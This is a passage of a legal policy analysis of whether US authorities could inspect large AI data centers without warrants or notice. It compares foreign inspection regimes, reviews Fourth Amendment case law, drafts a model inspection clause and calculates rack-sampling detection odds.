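The 2018 rules relied on the Cybersecurity Law to penalize companies that refused an inspection. Under the law as passed in 2016, authorities first had to order the company to correct the violation. If the company ignored the order or the case was serious, it could be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $70,000), and responsible staff 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Even the maximum company fine was a tiny fraction of the cost of one rack of recent AI chips. But few companies would want a dispute with the police, and the 2018 rules also allowed separate penalties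 for refusing to cooperate with counterterrorism work. Legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*.

### The new Chinese rules

The ministry issued replacement rules on August 7, 2026, and they took effect on October 1. According to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026), they make data processing, personal information and algorithms a more explicit part of police inspections.

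Xinhua's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026), the state news agency's copy of the ministry's announcement, emphasizes reducing the burden on companies. Before police inspect sites in a particular industry, they must inform the internet regulator and the industry's regulator, and they should try to inspect jointly. The rules encourage online checks where possible. Only police at the prefecture level or above may organize remote tests that probe a network for weaknesses. These provisions could mean fewer visits, but they mainly coordinate government bodies and do not give a company a neutral person to hear its objections.

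An earlier version of the rules, the Ministry of Public Security's *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, went further than the 2018 text. This draft for public comment called for a yearly on-site inspection of operators of critical infrastructure and of networks in the third security level or above, which matters for large data centers. It also let police test systems for weaknesses during a visit, kept the requirement for two officers and a written notice, and required police not to disrupt normal operations. The final wording may differ.

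A yearly schedule would count in a statute's favor under the *Burger* test. But the draft also allowed special inspections "when necessary", so the schedule would not have limited how often police could inspect.

### The powers side by side

| Legal basis | Notice to the company | Court approval beforehand | Sanction for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance regulation, Article 14 | None required | If national law requires it | Set by each country |
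| Digital Services Act, Article 69 | No minimum; a formal decision sets the date | If national law requires it | Up to 1% of annual revenue, plus up to 5% of average daily revenue per day |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 (models) | Deadline in the request; no entry to premises | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of annual revenue |
| AI Act, Article 75a (systems) | None required before the visit | If national law requires it | Up to €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, plus up to 5% of average daily revenue per day |
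| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 32 | Random checks allowed | Depends on national law | Set by each country |
| UK 2018 regulations, as the bill would extend them | None required; entry at a reasonable time | No | Up to £10 million or 2% of annual revenue; £17 million or 4% for more serious breaches |
| Chinese police inspection rules | None required for on-site visits under the 2018 rules | No | Up to 500,000 yuan for the company under the 2016 law, since amended |

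## Could US data centers lawfully be inspected at short notice?

If Congress created the compute registry and let inspectors enter the 1,000-rack site without a warrant, on a day's notice or none, the operator and its tenants would probably sue. The government would have to show that data centers are a closely regulated industry, that inspectors need to enter without a warrant, and that the statute limits them tightly enough. Good drafting could meet the third requirement. The first two are much harder to prove, but the agency wouldn't have to prove them if it got a warrant before each visit.

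The companies could sue before any inspector arrived. In *Patel* the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a business may challenge an inspection law on its face, rather than only as applied in a particular inspection. The Court rejected Los Angeles's argument that such a challenge must fail because some searches would be lawful anyway, for example if the hotel agreed or the police had a warrant. It reasoned that those searches do not depend on the ordinance, so a judge should consider only the ones that do. The registry agency therefore could not defend a warrantless entry power by pointing out that most companies would let its inspectors in.

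A court would probably accept that the government has a substantial interest in knowing where large numbers of accelerators are. In states in the Tenth Circuit, the government would also need facts showing that a registry serves that interest.

### Whether data centers are closely regulated

The government's best argument is that large data centers, like junkyards, pose a clear risk to the public. The Court in *Patel* counted junkyards among the industries that pose such a risk because they were the main market for stolen cars, even though a junkyard is not dangerous in the way a mine is. Large data centers are similarly central to AI, since companies train nearly all of the most capable models there. If such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, the data center is a natural place to control the risk.

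The companies would compare themselves to hotels, which the Court found were not "intrinsically dangerous". Like data centers, hotels house strangers' activities, some of them criminal, but the Court pointed out that people can misuse practically any business premises. Much of what data centers run is harmless, such as payroll systems and video. A hall full of accelerators does not threaten its neighbors the way a store of explosives would, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI models are.

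The junkyard comparison works fairly well for the few sites that can train a frontier model but badly for data centers in general, so a statute covering every server room would almost certainly fail on this point.

The government would also point to existing rules, especially export controls. Morgan Lewis' *Global data center projects face expanding US national security scrutiny* (2026) explains that these can affect data center operators, financiers, vendors and service providers. It advises companies to examine who their customers are, how they allocate computing power, and any signs that chips are being diverted. An operator that follows this advice has some reason to expect questions from officials.

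But export rules apply to goods and transactions. A machine tool maker may face similar rules, but nobody would call its factory closely regulated for that reason alone. King & Spalding's *Navigating Enforcement Risks Facing Data Centers* describes AI chips as highly regulated, but the problems it discusses arise mainly when American companies supply data centers abroad. A company that buys its chips in the United States and keeps them there has much less to comply with.

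Disclosure laws on power and water help the government even less. In *Patel* the Court compared the rules for hotels to minimum wage laws, which apply so widely that they cannot make an industry closely regulated. It cited a brief from Google on this point, and Google would presumably make the same argument about its data centers.

A court would probably hold that data centers are not closely regulated under current law, because most of the factors that the Tenth Circuit used for the Kansas kennels weigh against the government. The government has no history of warrantless data center inspections to cite, few rules specific to the industry, and apparently no similar inspection law in any state. The only factor in its favor is the danger to the public.

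### Whether a new statute could supply the regulation

Congress could try to make data centers a closely regulated industry in the same statute that authorizes the inspections. The main objection, from Justice Brennan's dissent in *Burger*, is that citing the inspections themselves as proof of close regulation would be "obvious bootstrapping". The majority in *Patel* seems to have agreed, since it remarked that Los Angeles had been wise not to argue that its ordinance made hotels closely regulated.

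The rest of a statute can help show that an industry is closely regulated, even if the statute is new. New York had regulated vehicle dismantlers for only nine years when the police entered Burger's yard. The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected an argument that the state had too few rules, holding that the number of pages is not decisive. The main consideration is whether the rules are comprehensive and specific enough that an owner must know to expect inspectors.

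A compute registry could look very much like the junkyard law. Like dismantlers, data center companies would register, pay a fee, and keep a record of their stock, in this case every accelerator that arrived or left. If *Burger* were the only precedent, this might be enough to make warrantless inspections lawful.

The companies would reply that dismantlers belonged to an old trade that had long been inspected. The closest predecessors of today's data centers are the computer bureaus of the 1960s, which bank examiners could inspect only because the bureaus did bookkeeping for banks. The government would cite the passage on nuclear power in *Dewey*, but that passage concerned an industry with enormous potential hazards and a carefully designed inspection program, so it would help the government only if Congress seriously regulated data centers.

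Congress would therefore need to regulate how companies run these sites. It could require locked storage for spare accelerators, identity checks on anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power, prompt reports of thefts, and minimum protection for model weights. These requirements would answer Brennan's complaint that no rule governed how a dismantler ran the yard.

Congress could also bring the operating rules into force first and allow warrantless entry two years later. Anyone who built a site after that date would have known about the inspections, which partly answers Justice Stewart's objection in *Dewey* about owners who were already in business. In the meantime, the agency would inspect with warrants and could record how often companies refused. Under such a statute, limited to the largest AI sites, whether warrantless inspections were lawful would be a close question.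 A company that only rents out floor space could still argue that it belongs to a different industry.

### Whether inspectors need to enter without a warrant

Some evidence in a data center can disappear in seconds if an operator stops a computation. No inspector could get from the gate to the server hall that fast, so dropping the warrant requirement would not preserve this evidence. A duty to keep records would work better. Ansari points out that cloud companies already record chip-hours, accelerator types and power draw for billing and other commercial purposes, although these records leave out machines that companies run for themselves.

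Hardware takes longer to move, but it can still be moved within days. In December 2022 Elon Musk decided to empty Twitter's data center in Sacramento. According to Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally*, former employees had described how much work a clean shutdown would take. Musk brought in friends and staff from his other companies, along with a semi-truck and several moving vans. Business Insider reports that they moved more than 700 racks in three days. Musk later called the shutdown a mistake, because losing the servers caused repeated failures.

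At that pace, a crew working around the clock could remove 50 racks in about five hours and all 1,000 in a little over four days. Racks of recent AI chips would probably take longer because they are heavier and often have liquid cooling, but a company could save time by removing only the accelerators. Filling a hall with working machines is slower. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI began training at its first Memphis site 19 days after the first rack arrived.

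These figures support surprise visits, but they are a problem for a law that requires 24 hours' notice, because a day is long enough to remove 50 unregistered racks. If inspectors always announced their visits the day before, the government could hardly argue that getting a warrant would spoil the surprise. It would have a much better argument if the statute allowed inspectors to come unannounced.

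The agency could make unannounced visits without an exemption from the warrant requirement. It would plan its visits weeks ahead, and a judge could approve each one ex parte, so the company would learn of the visit only when inspectors arrived. The delay in getting a warrant would matter only in an emergency, such as if the agency suddenly learned that a company was loading accelerators onto trucks. Even then, officials can often prevent anything from being moved while they ask a judge for a warrant by telephone.

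The small number of visits also weakens the government's case for inspecting without a warrant. The police unit that inspected Burger's yard made 5 to 10 such inspections a day. At five a day, five days a week, it would have needed 1,300 warrants a year, while the registry agency would need about 40.

The government's best reply is Justice Scalia's point that the Supreme Court approved warrantless inspections in all four earlier industries, even though ex parte warrants were available. The government could add that a warrant protects a company very little when its site has already been chosen by lottery.

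In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the lobster boat case, the fisherman argued that Maine could have collected its data less intrusively, such as by recording positions less often. The First Circuit held that the government has to show a need for warrantless searches, but does not have to choose the least intrusive kind. A data center company in that circuit therefore could not win just by proposing that the agency check its accelerators remotely.

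The weakest part of the government's case is still its claim that inspections without a warrant are necessary. If warrants are a formality, obtaining 40 a year would be little burden on the agency. Unless Congress collected evidence that warrants had failed, a court that took *Patel* seriously would probably rule for the companies.

### A model inspection clause

The last condition is that the statute must do the work of a warrant. It has to tell owners what to expect and leave inspectors little discretion. Congress could do that with a clause like this:

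1. This section applies to any site whose accelerators can draw 25 megawatts or more, whether or not anyone has registered them.
2. The agency shall visit every site with at least 1,000 racks once each calendar year, along with 20 smaller sites that it chooses by lottery. It shall draw the dates by lottery and shall visit one in four of the large sites, also drawn by lottery, a second time that year. It may make no other routine visits.
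3. Two inspectors may enter between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on working days, for no more than two consecutive days. They need not announce the visit. On arrival they shall show credentials and send written notice to the operator and every tenant.
4. After they arrive, the inspectors shall draw 60 racks at random from a complete map of the site.
5. They may read and photograph the labels and serial numbers in those racks and compare them with the site's equipment database. They may ask staff to show that the machines in six of the racks, again drawn at random, actually work.
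6. They may not read stored data, model weights, customer records or logs of what the machines are computing.
7. If the operator or a tenant objects, the inspectors shall not use force. The agency may ask a federal judge to order the company to admit them. Until the judge rules, nobody may move the hardware or delete logs.
8. A company shall pay no penalty for objecting. It shall pay one if it disobeys the judge's order, moves hardware or deletes logs.

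This is much tighter than the law in *Burger*, which set no inspection schedule and no rules for how police chose a yard. The cap on visits also addresses Scalia's complaint that a minimum number of visits does not restrain inspectors. Wasil and colleagues see a precedent for data center inspections in an arms control treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured visits to count specific hardware.

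Without the chance of a second visit, a company that had just passed its only inspection of the year could break the rules until January with no risk of another inspection. Second visits add about five inspections a year, assuming 20 large sites.

The limit on hours hinders the agency little, since racks stay in one place. The First Circuit accepted round-the-clock tracking of lobstermen because they may haul their traps at almost any time, so tracking them only during business hours would have defeated the purpose.

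The clause covers unregistered accelerators so that a company cannot avoid inspection by not registering them. The Supreme Court rejected that loophole in *Burger*.

The rules on refusal follow the mining law, and they make warrantless entry less useful in practice. If a company refuses entry to an inspector who has no warrant, the agency has to start a court case. An inspector who already has a warrant can go back to the judge the same day and ask for a finding of contempt, so getting a warrant in advance is faster when a company is determined to resist.

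Congress should also authorize the agency to continue the same visits with warrants, under the same limits, if a court strikes down the part of the clause that allows warrantless inspections. Otherwise, one lawsuit could stop every inspection until Congress passed a new law.

### Why 60 racks are enough

A small random sample limits what inspectors see without making the visit pointless. Let N be the number of racks on the site, K the number that the company has misdeclared, and n the number that inspectors check. The probability of finding at least one misdeclared rack is

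P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For N = 1,000, K = 50 and n = 60, this gives

P = 1 − (950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941) ≈ 0.96

Inspectors would therefore catch the company about 96 percent of the time. The size of the site hardly affects the result. If the company had misdeclared 500 of 10,000 racks, also 5 percent, a sample of 60 would still include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, the sample size should be about three divided by the share of misdeclared racks the agency wants to be able to detect. For 5 percent, that is 3/0.05, or 60.

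Repeated visits help catch cheating on a smaller scale. If the company had misdeclared only 10 of the 1,000 racks, a single visit would miss them all 54 percent of the time. Four visits, each with a new sample, would miss them all only about 8 percent of the time, assuming the number of misdeclared racks stayed the same.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognize a bad rack when they check it. If they mistook dummy servers for real ones half the time, the chance of catching 50 bad racks would fall from 96 to about 79 percent, and they would have to check about 120 racks to bring it back to 96. The model clause therefore lets them ask staff to show that some of the machines work.

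It also assumes the racks stay where they are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that a company could move chips during an inspection into an area that inspectors have already checked or will not visit. It suggests checking items that leave the building and using video surveillance. At the 1,000-rack site, the inspectors could announce the sampled racks in small batches so staff could not prepare the later ones.

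Finally, the sample can only include racks on the map, so finding hidden halls requires another method. Baker and colleagues would sample accelerators instead, checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. An agency could start from manufacturers' sales records and ask each buyer to produce chips with particular serial numbers. A chip that nobody can produce would give the agency a reason to look further.

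### Four ways to get in

Congress and the agency could choose among four legal routes, or combine them.

| Route | Speed | Legal risk | New legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute allowing entry without a warrant | Same day if the company cooperates; days or longer if it refuses | High, because courts may decide that data centers are not closely regulated or that warrants would work | Yes: a power to enter, operating rules for large sites, and detailed limits on inspectors |
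| Ex parte warrant | Same day, if the agency gets the warrant before the visit | Low, if a neutral plan selects the site and the warrant is specific | Yes: a power to enter and a registry to check against |
| License condition | Same day, because a refusal puts the license at risk | Medium; higher for existing sites and for conditions that go beyond the purpose of the license | Yes for a general license; probably not for export approvals that a company can decline |
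| Contract | Whatever the parties agree, including no notice | Low, if the company is free to decline | Usually none |

Contracts, such as leases of federal land or government purchases of computing power, are the quickest way to start inspections. But a company without such a contract owes the government no access, and one planning to cheat would probably avoid signing.

Licensing gives the agency more leverage than any other route because a company that refuses an inspection may have to stop work. It would also cause the longest debate in Congress, over who needs a license and what companies must do to get one besides accepting inspections.

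The ex parte warrant is the best basis for a first inspection program. Under the model clause, the agency would file about 45 applications a year, and operators would get no advance notice of inspections. The warrants would work even if a court decided that data centers have as much Fourth Amendment protection as the Idaho plumbing business in *Marshall v. Barlow's*.

### Cameras and trackers that stay behind

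Seals, cameras or trackers could monitor a data center in the months between visits, and *Thompson* seems at first to permit them. In that case, the First Circuit approved a device that records a boat's position every minute. It reasoned that the tracker leaves no discretion to abuse, because it treats every boat alike, and that it collects only times and positions.

The decision helps a data center regulator less than this suggests, because the lobstermen had conceded in the trial court that theirs was a closely regulated industry, and data center companies would not concede that. The First Circuit did not let Thompson withdraw the concession, and it left open whether *Patel* had changed the standard for such industries. When Thompson asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, Maine described the lobstermen's concessions at the start of its *Brief in Opposition* (2026).

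In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, because they had physically intruded on private property. Thompson's lawyers argued in the *Thompson Reply* (2026) that federal appeals courts disagree about whether this rule limits warrantless administrative searches. The Supreme Court refused to hear Thompson's case, which left that question unsettled too. ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reports that about 1,200 Maine lobster fishermen hold the federal permits that subject them to tracking.

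An agency must still show that an industry is closely regulated before it can copy Maine's program and track people continuously without a court's approval. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* therefore goes too far in warning that any agency can now do this, though the warning is more convincing for the many trades that lower courts have already classed as closely regulated.

If a court accepted that large AI sites were closely regulated, the result would depend on what the device recorded. A tracker that reported only an accelerator's location would be less intrusive than Maine's lobster-boat tracker, because the chip normally stays in a rack, while a lobsterman may use the boat for personal trips. A government camera in a server hall would show staff, visitors and the layout of the equipment. Sensors for power and network traffic would reveal the most. Ansari describes software that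 identified AI training from such data and measurements from the machines, with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it. A court could not easily say that such a sensor collects only limited information.

A safer design is for the company to own the cameras and keep the recordings. California requires gun dealers to film their entrances, gun displays and sales counters around the clock, with sound indoors, and to store the recordings for at least a year. Dealers and gun rights groups sued, and on August 27, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in *Richards v. Newsom*. The panel held that recording alone was not a search, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the state entered their premises or obtained any recordings. It also held that the dealers did not become agents of the state just by obeying the law, and that there was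 no taking of property because the government had not taken possession of anything.

One judge, Kenneth Lee, dissented in part because he thought the law gave inspectors too much freedom to enter the homes of dealers who worked there. The majority answered that the power to inspect came from other laws, which the plaintiffs had not challenged.

Congress could use the same design for data centers by requiring operators to film their loading docks and the doors of their server halls, keep the recordings for a year, and certify annually that the cameras work. Many operators already have cameras in these places. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, this duty would not be a search, so the government would not have to prove that data centers are closely regulated. The agency would need a warrant, a subpoena or the company's consent to see the recordings. If an inspection found 50 racks missing,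 the agency could ask for the loading dock recordings to see when the racks left.
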